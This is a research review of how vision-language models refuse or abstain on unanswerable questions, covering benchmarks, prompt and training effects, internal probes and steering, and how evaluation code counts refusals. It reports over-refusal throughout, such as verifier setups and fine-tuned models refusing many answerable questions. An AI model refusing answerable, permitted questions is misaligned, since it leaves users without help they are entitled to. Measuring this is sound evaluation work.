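*Knowing When Not to Answer* also tests multi-agent systems, in which several model instances work on a question together. One instance, the reasoner, proposes an answer. Another, the verifier, receives the same question and evidence and either approves the answer or replaces it with "I Don't Know". The table compares this arrangement with the model alone, both under the standard prompt. Accuracy is strict accuracy on the answerable questions, so a refusal counts as an error.

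| Model and questions | Unanswerable refused, alone | Unanswerable refused, with verifier | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, exams | 1.2% | 82.9% | 60.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5, exams | 4.9% | 61.7% | 68.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, exams | 4.0% | 56.2% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, documents | 17.0% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5, documents | 2.0% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 55.8% |
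| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, documents | 3.6% | 64.4% | 58.2% | 45.0% |

With the verifier, models refused many unanswerable questions but also many answerable ones. Sonnet 4.5 refused 65.0% of all 553 exam questions, or about 360. About 210 of these were unanswerable, so it refused about 150 of the 300 answerable questions, or about half. By the same calculation, GPT-5 refused 22% of the answerable questions.

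These refusals are weak evidence that the system detected missing information. The verifier's prompt instructs it to abstain if the answer is wrong, the reasoning is poor or evidence is missing, and includes the line "incorrect approval is worse than abstaining". An "I Don't Know" may therefore mean only that the verifier rejected the reasoner's answer or reasoning.

The trade-off between accuracy and refusal remained when the two instances could exchange up to three rounds of feedback. On the exam questions, GPT-5's accuracy recovered from 53.6% to 59.1%, but the share of unanswerable questions it refused fell from 61.7% to 45.8%.

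### When the retrieved documents don't help

Many systems search for documents or images and pass them to the model with the question. This search can fail even when the user's own image arrives intact. *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Moratelli, Davis and colleagues, 2026) introduces VLM-DeflectionBench to study this problem, and uses "deflection" to mean a refusal. The benchmark has 2,775 samples, most of them factual questions about an image. For example, a question may require the model to identify the subject and then look up a fact about it.

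The models received each question with no retrieved material, with only the right material, with a mix of right and misleading material, and with only misleading material. They were prompted to rely on the evidence and to abstain if unsure. GPT-4o graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not an attempt. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Refused, no material | Refused, only misleading material | Wrong, only misleading material | Refused, only right material |
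|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.5% | 61.2% | 34.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 76.1% | 22.2% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.8% | 87.0% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 88.3% | 11.1% | 41.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 70.9% | 83.8% | 15.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.5% | 13.7% | 83.9% | 5.1% |

The models that refused most often when the material was misleading also tended to refuse when it was right. Claude Opus 4 gave few wrong answers in either case, but it refused 41.7% of the questions for which it had the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B rarely refused. Opus 4 would rank far above GPT-5 on the misleading material alone, but GPT-5 was much more accurate with the right material, at 73.1% against 49.1%.

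GPT-5 refused only 1.5% of the questions that came with no material. This isn't comparable to a refusal rate on missing images, because GPT-5 still had the user's image if there was one and could answer some of the questions without the material. It answered 23.7% of them correctly, and Moratelli and colleagues suspect that it had seen some of the data in training.

How the questions were selected also lowers some of the rates in the first column. Moratelli and colleagues kept a question only if four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-32B, each answered it incorrectly without retrieved material. A refusal by any of the four ruled the question out, so those models will have low refusal rates on the remaining questions under similar conditions.

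Misleading text can also make a model refuse when an image contains the answer. On 266 questions whose answer was in an image, Keye-1.5-8B refused 19.2% of the time when the misleading material was images and 82.8% when it was text. Its accuracy fell from 9.4% to 0.9%, so most of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. Claude Opus 4's refusal rate rose less, from 50.8% to 63.2%, and its accuracy fell from 35.3% to 28.9%.

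### Asking for what is missing

A refusal is more useful if it tells the user how to fix the problem. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 models would ask for a simple change, such as moving an object that blocks the view, improving a noisy image or adding strokes to a sketch. In the multiple-choice version, a model can name the object, choose "I do not know" or choose a request. After a valid request, the model gets a new image and another turn. A wrong name or "I do not know" ends the attempt and counts as a failure, even when the refusal is justified.

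The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* reports that models identified clearly visible objects 79.8% of the time on average, and 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for a better view first. In the test that hid objects behind blocks, the averages were 98.3% with the object visible and 8.2% with it hidden. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini all scored zero on the hidden objects and almost never chose to move the blocks.

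These three models have higher overall scores, including 34.0% for o4-mini and 24.8% for GPT-5.2, but a higher score doesn't mean that a model asked for help. GPT-5.2 scored 93.6% on tightly cropped photographs while making almost no requests. De Min and colleagues suspect that the photographs were in its training data. They had removed questions that models answered correctly at first sight in at least a quarter of attempts, but that filter can keep a question that only the strongest models can answer.

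A high number of requests can also be misleading. De Min and colleagues replaced the valid requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. InternVL3-8B then correctly chose requests 90% less often, but LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna chose them more often, in 49% of cases instead of 37%. Its requests seem to have been a substitute for "I do not know" rather than a way to get a better view.

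The answer format changed how the models ranked at asking for help, including which one came first, although multiple-choice accuracy and the rate of valid requests in free replies aren't directly comparable. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 4.5%, because it tended to choose "I do not know", but it had the second-highest rate of valid requests when it could reply freely, at 10.5%. InternVL3-1B had the highest multiple-choice accuracy of the open models, at 27.1%, but made valid requests in only 3.9% of its free replies.

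De Min and colleagues also trained two of the models with rewards for correct answers and valid requests. When the reward for a request was half that for a correct answer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, and it made about one request per question. When the two rewards were equal, it averaged 15.1 requests per question and rarely reached a correct answer.

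## How instructions and training change the refusal rate

Differences in prompts were the best-supported explanation for the gap between published refusal rates, but those studies also differed in their questions and models. Suresh and colleagues changed only the instruction. They gave three open models the same 900 questions from *MoHoBench*, a 2026 benchmark of more than 12,000 unanswerable questions about images, and compared the replies question by question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 32% and 80% of the questions, depending on the instruction and its position in the prompt.

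### Three instructions in two positions

The evidence instruction told the model to refuse, and explain why, if the answer "does not have enough evidence in the image or is uncertain". The safety instruction told it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. The general instruction told it to refuse anything that "should not be answered", without further criteria. Each instruction appeared before the question in one run and after it in another. The table gives the share of the 900 questions that each model refused.

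| Instruction | Position | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Evidence | Before | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Evidence | After | 33.3% | 57.3% | 79.9% |
| Safety | Before | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |
| Safety | After | 24.2% | 26.8% | 32.3% |
| General | Before | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| General | After | 47.0% | 45.0% | 62.0% |

The evidence instruction raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving it after the question lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points in both InternVL3 models and raised it by 15 points in Qwen. All three instructions refer to "the following" question or request, even when they come after it, so the comparison may partly reflect how each model handles that mismatched wording.

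The prompt also changes how the models rank by refusal rate. Without an instruction, Qwen's rate is 8 points higher than InternVL3-8B's. The two are level when the evidence instruction comes first, but Qwen's rate is 23 points higher when that instruction comes last. InternVL3-2B refuses about half as often as InternVL3-8B without an instruction, but slightly more often when the general instruction follows the question.

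The safety instruction works as a control because it mentions refusing but gives no reason to refuse these harmless questions. It had little effect on Qwen but nearly doubled InternVL3-2B's refusals when it came first. Only 12 of those 244 refusals mentioned safety, so merely mentioning refusal may have been enough to make this model refuse more often.

When the general instruction came before the question, InternVL3-2B refused 384 questions that it had previously answered, and in 259 of those cases it gave insufficient evidence as the reason. The instruction doesn't mention evidence, so the model can't have copied that reason from the prompt, which is some sign that it responded to the question and image.

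When the evidence instruction came after the question, Qwen refused 407 more questions than it did without an instruction. About 189 of these refusals had little to do with missing visual detail, because the questions were subjective or philosophical. Qwen's refusal rate on such questions rose from 6% to 68%. The instruction's words "or is uncertain" cover these questions, so Qwen was following the instruction.

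### Different refusals behind the same total

Qwen switched between answering and refusing on 133 of the 900 questions when the safety instruction was moved from before the question to after it. It refused 63 questions it had previously answered and answered 70 it had previously refused, so its total refusals fell only from 298 to 291.

If a is the share of questions that go from answer to refusal and b is the share that go the other way, then

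change in refusal rate = a − b

share of questions that switch = a + b.

Here 7.0% of the questions switch from answer to refusal and 7.8% switch from refusal to answer, so the refusal rate falls by only 0.8 points although 14.8% of the questions switch. Across the three models and three instructions, moving the instruction switched 13.7% to 23.6% of the questions. Sometimes the refusal rate changes more. Qwen had the most switching with the evidence instruction, where 173 questions went from answer to refusal and only 39 went from refusal to answer.

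Many of these questions are probably borderline, so a small change in the prompt is enough to switch the model between answering and refusing. Some switching may also be ordinary variation between runs, which an evaluator can measure by running the same prompt twice.

On a benchmark that includes answerable questions, changing which questions a model answers would also affect its conditional accuracy, the share of answered questions it gets right. This could happen even if two prompts give the same coverage, because the model may answer different questions under each. Instructions can also affect accuracy more directly. Asadi and colleagues found that models score lower when told to guess without an image than when the image is removed without telling them.

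### Training a model to refuse

Suresh and colleagues also trained each model on 10,000 examples with four common methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the replies in the training examples. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, with the original model as a reference. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that favours the preferred reply, and needs no reference model. SimPO also uses preferred and rejected replies without a reference model, but leaves out supervised fine-tuning.

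The next table gives refusal rates on the same 900 questions with no instruction in the prompt.

| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

In the InternVL3 models, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO raised the refusal rate far more than any instruction did. Adding the evidence instruction before the question raised the fine-tuned models' rate by only 5 to 12 points, because they already refused almost everything. DPO had a small effect on InternVL3-8B and a very large one on Qwen, so an evaluator can't predict a model's refusal rate from the training method alone.

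Many of the new refusals were mixed responses. After ORPO training, the judge model labelled 755 of InternVL3-2B's 900 replies as refusals and 145 as answers. Of the 900 replies, 299 were also flagged as mixed, a flag that could apply to either label. If all 299 were refusals, 456 unmixed refusals remain. If all 145 answers were mixed, 601 remain. Unmixed refusals therefore make up between 51% and 67% of replies, well below the reported refusal rate of 84%.

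### What the controls could miss

A model that refuses 95% of unanswerable questions may have learned to refuse everything, so Suresh and colleagues asked each trained model to explain what was in each of the 176 test images. None of the 12 models ever refused. They also tested the models on 650 items from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.9 points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. But the interval for the fine-tuned Qwen ran from −4.8 to +0.5, so a loss of several points is still possible.

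These controls rule out blanket refusal, but neither uses questions like MoHoBench's. Requests to describe a picture are always answerable and easy to recognise, and MMMU's exam questions also look different from MoHoBench's. A model could therefore refuse every question worded like MoHoBench's, answerable or not, and still pass both tests. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched answerable questions.

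*Dr. No* tested LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice version of UNK-VQA. Adding a prompt that encouraged the model to abstain raised its accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%.

The drawback isn't always so large. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,404 pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. One question in each pair is answerable. The other isn't, because a wall hides the decisive event, the video stops before an unpredictable outcome, or the full video doesn't contain the answer. The standard prompt doesn't mention abstaining, and the guided prompt includes an instruction to say "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. The table shows how often seven of the models refused.

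| Model | Unanswerable, standard | Unanswerable, guided | Answerable, standard | Answerable, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 29% | 74% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
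| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

Most models refused far more unanswerable questions with the guided prompt and lost almost no accuracy on the answerable ones. Gemma, the exception in the table, refused a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The ranking changed here too, as Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from well behind Gemini 2.5 Flash to slightly ahead.

The over-refusal rate is low partly because, in the pairs with unpredictable outcomes, the answerable video shows the outcome itself, so the model hardly has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A test with subtler evidence might produce more over-refusals.

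Pramono and colleagues also tried a prompt that required a structured reply, with one field for the reason and another for the final answer. It changed the refusal rate on unanswerable questions by six points or fewer for 14 of the 16 models. Croteau and Heffernan's mathematics study found high refusal rates with a prompt that included an "isSolvable" field. If structure alone has little effect, those rates more likely came from the explicit option to call a problem unsolvable.

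An average refusal rate over several kinds of unanswerable question can hide a weakness with visual input. In a separate evaluation with the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 54.6% of questions whose wording contained a false premise, such as a ball colour that didn't exist, but only 6.5% of questions about videos that stopped before an unpredictable outcome. All 16 models detected problems in the wording more often than gaps in the video.

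### Asking whether the question is answerable

A model that answers an unanswerable question may still identify it as unanswerable when asked directly. *From Knowing to Abstaining* tests this on the 300 test questions of VAD-R, half of which are unanswerable. In direct answering, the model receives only the image and question, and a judge model decides whether it answered or abstained. In explicit judgement, the model first replies yes or no to "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?"

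Eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly, but correctly judged 78.0% of them unanswerable when asked whether each question could be answered. For three closed models, the rate rose from 16.3% to 94.9%. Both groups also wrongly treated more of the answerable questions as unanswerable when asked. This error rose from zero to 22.8% for the open models and from 2.0% to 31.6% for the closed models.

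Greater caution explains only part of the change. The closed models' success rate on unanswerable questions minus their error rate on answerable ones is 14.3 points in direct answering and 63.3 in explicit judgement. Answering "no" more often regardless of the question would not raise this score. The models could therefore distinguish many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but they didn't act on the difference when they had to give an answer.

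VAD-R's choice of questions probably favours explicit judgement. It kept unanswerable questions only if a second model confirmed that they were unanswerable, which removes cases that another strong model might also find hard to judge.

The paper's training method, Rep2Act, teaches a model to write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before the rest of its reply. With this training, the share of VAD-R questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose to answer or abstain rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks made by other groups, from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. Much of what the model learned seems to have been specific to VAD-R.

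### Reading a signal inside the model

The gap between judging and answering suggests that models' internal states contain information about missing evidence that their replies don't reflect. Researchers look for this information by probing those states. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, which is 50% for guessing.

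In Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal states, the direction that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions under the explicit-judgement prompt also separated them under direct answering. The AUROC was 90.0% under direct answering, compared with 92.0% under the explicit-judgement prompt. The model therefore encoded the distinction in much the same way even when it was not asked whether it could answer.

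Pramono and colleagues' probe might have succeeded by detecting that the model was about to refuse, so they repeated the test with only those unanswerable questions that the model had gone on to answer. They trained the probe on one type of question and tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUROC ranged from 51% to 88%, depending on the pair of types, and the average was close to the result for all questions. The probe could therefore detect some kinds of missing evidence even when the model answered, but for the worst pair it did no better than guessing, so the signal isn't the same for every kind.

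*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for a related problem, in which a model has the image but answers as if it didn't. The reply alone can't reveal this, so the paper runs each question with and without its image. It labels the with-image reply "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it could not tell. This rule is rough, because a model can use an image properly and still reach the answer it would have guessed without it.

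To stop the probe from relying on a question's topic, Ben-Levi and colleagues paraphrased each question four times and looked for paraphrases that produced opposite labels for the same image. On these pairs, simple probes of the main internal state were right 57% to 75% of the time across two models and three benchmarks. A classifier that saw only the text of the replies was right 45% to 67% of the time, and in one case the gap between the two methods was just over one percentage point. A probe that compared the internal states from runs with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%, but the labels also came from comparing those two runs.

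Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that the model sometimes builds a false image internally and sometimes answers from the text alone. Their probes worked best on short radiology questions, whose wording gives few clues. But separating the other benchmarks' questions by whether they seemed to need an image did not make the probes more accurate. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

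This study also had a different target from the other two. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* notes that a probe for mirage-like replies predicts a label for the response, whereas a probe for valid input predicts whether the evidence is there. Success at the first task doesn't show that a probe can do the second.

Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models. The reasoning models had expressed doubt in their written reasoning for 17% to 24% of these answers. Qwen3-VL Thinking expressed doubt most often, but overall it refused 29% of unanswerable questions, compared with 38% for the version without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more often with reasoning (49%) than without it (34%).

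### Changing the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers test whether a signal affects replies by changing it while the model is running. This technique is called activation steering.

Pramono and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for unanswerable and answerable questions. They then added this difference to the model's internal states on answerable questions and subtracted it on unanswerable ones. With the guided prompt, adding it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals on answerable questions from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered refusals on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. With the standard prompt, adding it raised refusals only from 0% to 1%, so the prompt seems to determine whether the difference can produce a refusal in this model. In LLaVA-Video-7B, the same kind of change raised refusals to about 50%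 under either prompt.

This is stronger evidence than a probe can provide, but it doesn't show that the model normally decides this way. The added refusals were all on questions the video answered, so the direction might represent a general readiness to refuse as well as missing evidence. The drop after subtraction is more suggestive, though a large artificial change can push the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

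Suresh and colleagues built their direction by comparing unanswerable questions the model had refused with unanswerable questions it had answered. Because the comparison included no answerable questions, the direction was not designed to separate answerable from unanswerable ones, but it can represent a tendency to refuse. Adding it raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, while random directions did not raise them in the two conditions tested. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, but this control has the same weakness as before.

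*Dr. No* steers the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method identifies three features linked to abstaining, which it strengthens, and three linked to answering, which it weakens. On UNK-VQA, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. This is a much better trade-off than the abstention prompt produced. Steering without the autoencoder came close, with 45.2% on unanswerable questions and 33.1% on answerable ones.

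The results on MM-UPD depended on why the question was unanswerable. *Dr. No* counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the original question and declines the altered one. When the image didn't fit the question, steering raised this score from 53.4% to 57.6%, the best result of any method in the comparison. When the right option was missing from the list, steering raised it from 24.6% to 30.2%, but rejecting answers the model had assigned a low probability reached 41.3%.

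## Recognising refusals in model output

Every refusal rate depends on a program, a model or a person deciding which replies are refusals. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from the Japanese licensing exams, they first counted 746 refusals from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. After they updated the parser that extracts an answer from each reply, they counted 813. The count rose from 260 to 289 for GPT-5 and from 486 to 524 for GPT-5 mini.

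Strict accuracy stays the same if the parser had already marked the extra 67 replies wrong, but conditional accuracy changes because it excludes refusals. If GPT-5 mini's number of correct answers stayed the same, the parser alone would raise its conditional accuracy without images from 60.6% to 61.7%.

### A field for refusing

Croteau and Heffernan identified refusals only from the "isSolvable" field, which had a value in every run, so they never had to interpret free text such as "I cannot see the image".

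This rule ignores contradictions between the field and the text. If a model sets the field to true but writes that it can't see the figure and assumes the shape is a square, the reply counts as an answer. If the model sets the field to false but still gives a number, the reply counts as a refusal and the number gets no credit, even if it is right.

The value "false" can also have several causes. Grok 4 returned it in 357 runs that included the figure. The model may have failed to read the figure or misunderstood the question, and an evaluator would have to read its list of missing information to tell which.

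Xun and colleagues' format has no field for refusing, so recognising a GPT-5 refusal requires checking that the answer list is empty, the reasoning explains that the figure is missing, and the record shows no error. A program that checks only the answer list can't distinguish a refusal from a broken reply.

Models don't always follow the required format either. In *GroundingME* (2026), a benchmark that includes requests the model should reject, 98.61% of Qwen3-VL-8B's replies had the required format, and a set of rules repaired the rest. Those irregular replies could include a disproportionate number of refusals, since a model that declines to answer may also ignore the format.

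### An option for refusing

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can add an option such as "cannot be answered". The parser then needs no special rule for refusals, because the model refuses by choosing a letter. But with four ordinary options and one for refusing, a model that guesses at random will appear to recognise 20% of the unanswerable questions.

Some models also prefer certain letters. On the Japanese questions whose options are pictures, Hulu-Med 14B, a medical model, chose option D more often than D was correct, by 9 percentage points. If D had been the option for refusing, this preference would have looked like caution. Varying the position of the refusal option across questions would reveal it.

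A model may also ignore the "cannot be answered" option and write "I can't tell from the picture". A parser that looks for a letter or the exact wording of an option will miss this reply, while a language model that compares meanings can match it to the option. If the question is unanswerable, the parser would mark the reply wrong even though the language model would mark it right.

### Searching for refusal phrases

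OpenCompass' *VLMEvalKit* is a widely used open-source toolkit that runs multimodal models on many benchmarks. One version of its matching code searches each reply for four fixed phrases. They are a refusal to help with pictures of people, a statement that the model can't process a file, "I'm sorry, but without the image provided", and "Cannot determine the answer". If the code finds one, it records the letter Z, which stands for no valid option. The list misses GPT-5's Japanese explanations and most of its English ones, including "I don't see an image". The code also misses the third phrase if the model types a curved apostrophe instead of a straight one.

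The search can also match replies that choose an option. It runs before the code looks for an option letter, so the reply "D. Cannot determine the answer" becomes Z even when D is the correct option. Replies that combine a refusal with a guess can be scored differently depending on their wording. "I'm sorry, but without the image provided, I would guess B" becomes Z, but "I cannot see the image, so I would guess B" can become B.

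All four phrases lead to the same letter, so the saved result doesn't show whether the model refused because of a restriction on pictures of people, a failed upload or a missing image.

A model that writes out its reasoning may write early on that the image is unclear, then examine it further and answer confidently. A phrase search over the whole output would count this as a refusal. In September 2025, OpenCompass added a setting that separates the reasoning from the final reply. It also added a new file format, because a cell in the spreadsheet format holds at most 32,767 characters. Longer outputs are cut off at the end, where the answer or refusal usually appears.

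### What answer parsers do with a refusal

Most evaluation programs look for an answer rather than a refusal, so they handle refusals by their rule for replies that contain no answer. In *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2024) choose an option at random when a multiple-choice reply contains no valid answer. For open questions, they mark such a reply wrong.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions with four options each. It answers 500 correctly and 300 wrongly, and refuses the other 200. If refusals count as errors, its accuracy is 50%. If the program replaces each refusal with a random option, the expected gain is

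200 × 1/4 = 50 correct answers,

which raises accuracy to 55%. A second model that answers every question and gets 520 right would rank first under one rule and second under the other.

The gain also varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of about six answers (the square root of 200 × 1/4 × 3/4), so it will usually be between 38 and 62. Once the program has replaced a refusal with a letter, the saved predictions no longer show that the model refused.

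The original 2023 MMBench evaluation can also fall back on a random option, but it rarely does so for a refusal, because a language model first tries to match the reply to an option and can report that none fits. MMBench also asks each question several times with the options in different positions, and gives credit only if every answer is correct. For a question with four options, four random choices are all correct with probability (1/4)^4, so answering even 200 such questions at random would add less than one correct answer on average.

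VLMEvalKit first tries exact matching and then uses a language model to extract the choice from a reply (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *VLMEvalKit*). According to the toolkit's *Quickstart*, the second step requires an API key for the language model. Without a key, the toolkit uses exact matching alone. Two evaluators can therefore run the same command on the same replies and get different scores if only one has set an API key.

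| Program | Result for a multiple-choice reply with no recognisable option |
|---|---|
| MMMU's own evaluation, 2024 | A random option |
| MMBench's original evaluation, 2023 | An error if the language model finds no match, or a random draw if the matching itself fails |
| VLMEvalKit, exact matching only | Z, which counts as an error |
| VLMEvalKit with a language model, 2024–2025 code | Z if the language model finds no match, or a random draw from the options and Z after three failed attempts |
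| JMed48k, 2026 | An error |

All of these programs count the question in the total. VLMEvalKit can also run MMMU, so MMMU's own program may replace a refusal with a random letter while VLMEvalKit counts the same refusal as an error.

The toolkit's version can also affect scores. In August 2025, OpenCompass changed the matching rules so that more replies go to the language model, and reported slightly higher scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. OpenCompass warns that the toolkit isn't designed to reproduce the exact scores in benchmark papers.

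A parser can also mistake a refusal for an answer. For CMMMU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMMU, VLMEvalKit counts how often each option letter appears in the reply, looking first for letters in brackets and then for letters without brackets. "A clear image is needed to answer this" contains the letter A, so it would count towards option A.

A stricter parser is less likely to record a choice the model didn't make. The parser in *MMCR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning across several sources, searches for an option letter, then for the text of an option, and returns "false" if it can't find a unique answer. It therefore gives a refusal the same value as a reply that names two options. It also misses some correct answers, so the number of "false" results is not a count of refusals.

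### A language model as judge

A judge model can recognise refusals in any wording or language, but it needs a precise definition of a refusal. Suresh and colleagues define an attempted answer to include replies that also contain refusal language, which suggests that every mixed response should count as an answer, but elsewhere they allow either label.

The judge model, Qwen3.5, often counted mixed responses as refusals. After ORPO training, InternVL3-2B gave 299 mixed responses, but the judge labelled only 145 responses as answers, so it must have counted at least 154 mixed responses as refusals. An evaluator who applied the written definition strictly would report a refusal rate at least 17 percentage points lower for the same replies.

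*Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its benchmark tests unified models, which generate images as well as text, on 1,050 pairs of picture-editing requests. One request in each pair is possible and the other is impossible, such as drying out the third pond from the left in a picture with only one pond.

The judge, Kimi-K3, reads the model's reasoning and must quote the words that declare the request impossible. To check each decision, a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the reply, and a person can read it in seconds. Expressions of uncertainty don't count, nor does a general statement that the model can't do the task. Suresh and colleagues would classify "I am unable to do this" as a generic refusal, but Shi and colleagues would not count it as a refusal.

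The quotation requirement also helps with replies that mention a problem but still comply. For example, a model may write that there is no third pond and then plan to add two more ponds before drying the third. A search for "there is no" would count this reply as a refusal, but Shi and colleagues put such replies in a separate group, "Acknowledge then Comply".

Some models declare a request impossible and then produce an edited image anyway. Shi and colleagues formally define abstention as refusing in words and generating no image. However, the interfaces of some models always return an image, so these models would score zero whatever they wrote. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues therefore counted a refusal in words even if an image followed. Under this lenient rule, the model BAGEL refused 55.0% of the impossible requests when the prompt explicitly allowed refusals. This figure measures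 what the model wrote, and a user who looked only at the returned images could miss the refusals.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Shi and colleagues checked the judge against three people on 200 replies, half of which the judge had labelled refusals. It matched the majority view on 197 (Cohen's kappa 0.970), wrongly labelling two replies as refusals and missing one refusal. All three people agreed on 92.0% of the replies, so some were ambiguous even to human readers.

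The equal halves ensured that the sample contained enough refusals to check, but they make the result harder to apply to a full test where refusals are rare. Let J be the number of replies that the judge labels refusals and K the number that it labels something else. Let f be the share of sampled refusals that people reject, and m the share of the other sampled replies that people call refusals. The estimated number of true refusals is then

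J × (1 − f) + K × m.

Without the prompt that allowed refusals, the judge found that the model UniREdit-BAGEL refused 0.4% of the 1,050 impossible requests, or about four. The sample gives f = 0.02 and m = 0.01, so the estimate is 4 × 0.98 + 1,046 × 0.01, or about 14 refusals, more than three times the judge's count. The increase comes from one missed refusal in a sample of 100.

In a larger check, two people labelled all 1,050 replies to impossible requests from each of five models, including UniREdit-BAGEL. For every model, the refusal rate from their labels was within 0.2 percentage points of the judge's. An evaluator who can't label so many replies should at least label a larger sample of the replies that the judge did not call refusals.

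### Gemma 4's ambiguous non-answers

Some outputs contain too little text for any judge to assess. When Xun and colleagues removed the images from questions whose options are pictures, about 22% of the predictions from Google's Gemma 4 31B were null, with no answer recorded. About another 22% contained short Japanese phrases such as "cannot determine without image".

The short phrases are evidence-based refusals. A null is harder to interpret, because Xun and colleagues' program also records a null when a request fails. In that case, a separate error field should describe the failure. A null without an error could be a refusal or a formatting fault.

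The number of questions behind these percentages is also unclear. Xun and colleagues give them for 121 questions, but elsewhere they count 223 questions with picture options, of which 185 have a fixed number of choices. Gemma refused about 27 times if only the phrases count and the total is 121, or about 98 times if the nulls also count and the total is 223.

Gemma's accuracy suggests that even the higher percentage, 44%, may miss some non-answers. Without images, Gemma answered 12 of the 185 questions correctly (6.5%), while random guessing would give 20.4%. If it had failed to answer only that share of the questions and guessed on the rest, it should have scored about 11.4%, or 21 correct answers. It may have returned other kinds of non-answer or favoured letters that were usually wrong.

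Xun and colleagues did not estimate Gemma's refusal rate on the other image questions, so they left its non-answers as errors and calculated alternative scores only for the two GPT-5 models. This was reasonable given the uncertainty. But they also state that refusal rates were essentially zero for all the other models, which their figures don't establish for Gemma.

### A procedure for labelling replies

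The evaluator should first save the complete output, including any reasoning, error message or notice that a content filter stopped the reply. An evaluator who saves only the extracted answer letter cannot correct parsing errors later. The record should also include the evaluation code version and the judge's instructions.

The next step is to label what the model did and why, before comparing its answer with the key. Otherwise, a refusal followed by a guess may look like an ordinary answer if the guess is right and a refusal if it is wrong. The examples in the table are invented.

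| Output | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I cannot see the chart, but it is probably B." | Mixed response, with B recorded | Missing evidence |
| "Probably B." | Hedged answer | None |
| An empty answer field and an explanation that the figure is missing | Refusal | Missing evidence |
| A null with no error and no explanation | Unresolved non-answer | Unknown |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | Refusal | Not stated |
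| A notice that the content filter stopped the reply | Refusal | Safety |
| A timeout or other API error | Technical failure | None |

Evaluators should label a refusal as unexplained if the model gives no reason, even when they can guess the cause. For example, a model may decline to name the people in a photograph for privacy reasons or because it can't recognise them.

API errors warrant a retry, but refusals and unexplained nulls don't. If the evaluator retries every request until the model answers, refusals disappear from the results. Even with a limit of five attempts, a model that refuses a question 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, has only a 33% chance of refusing every time.

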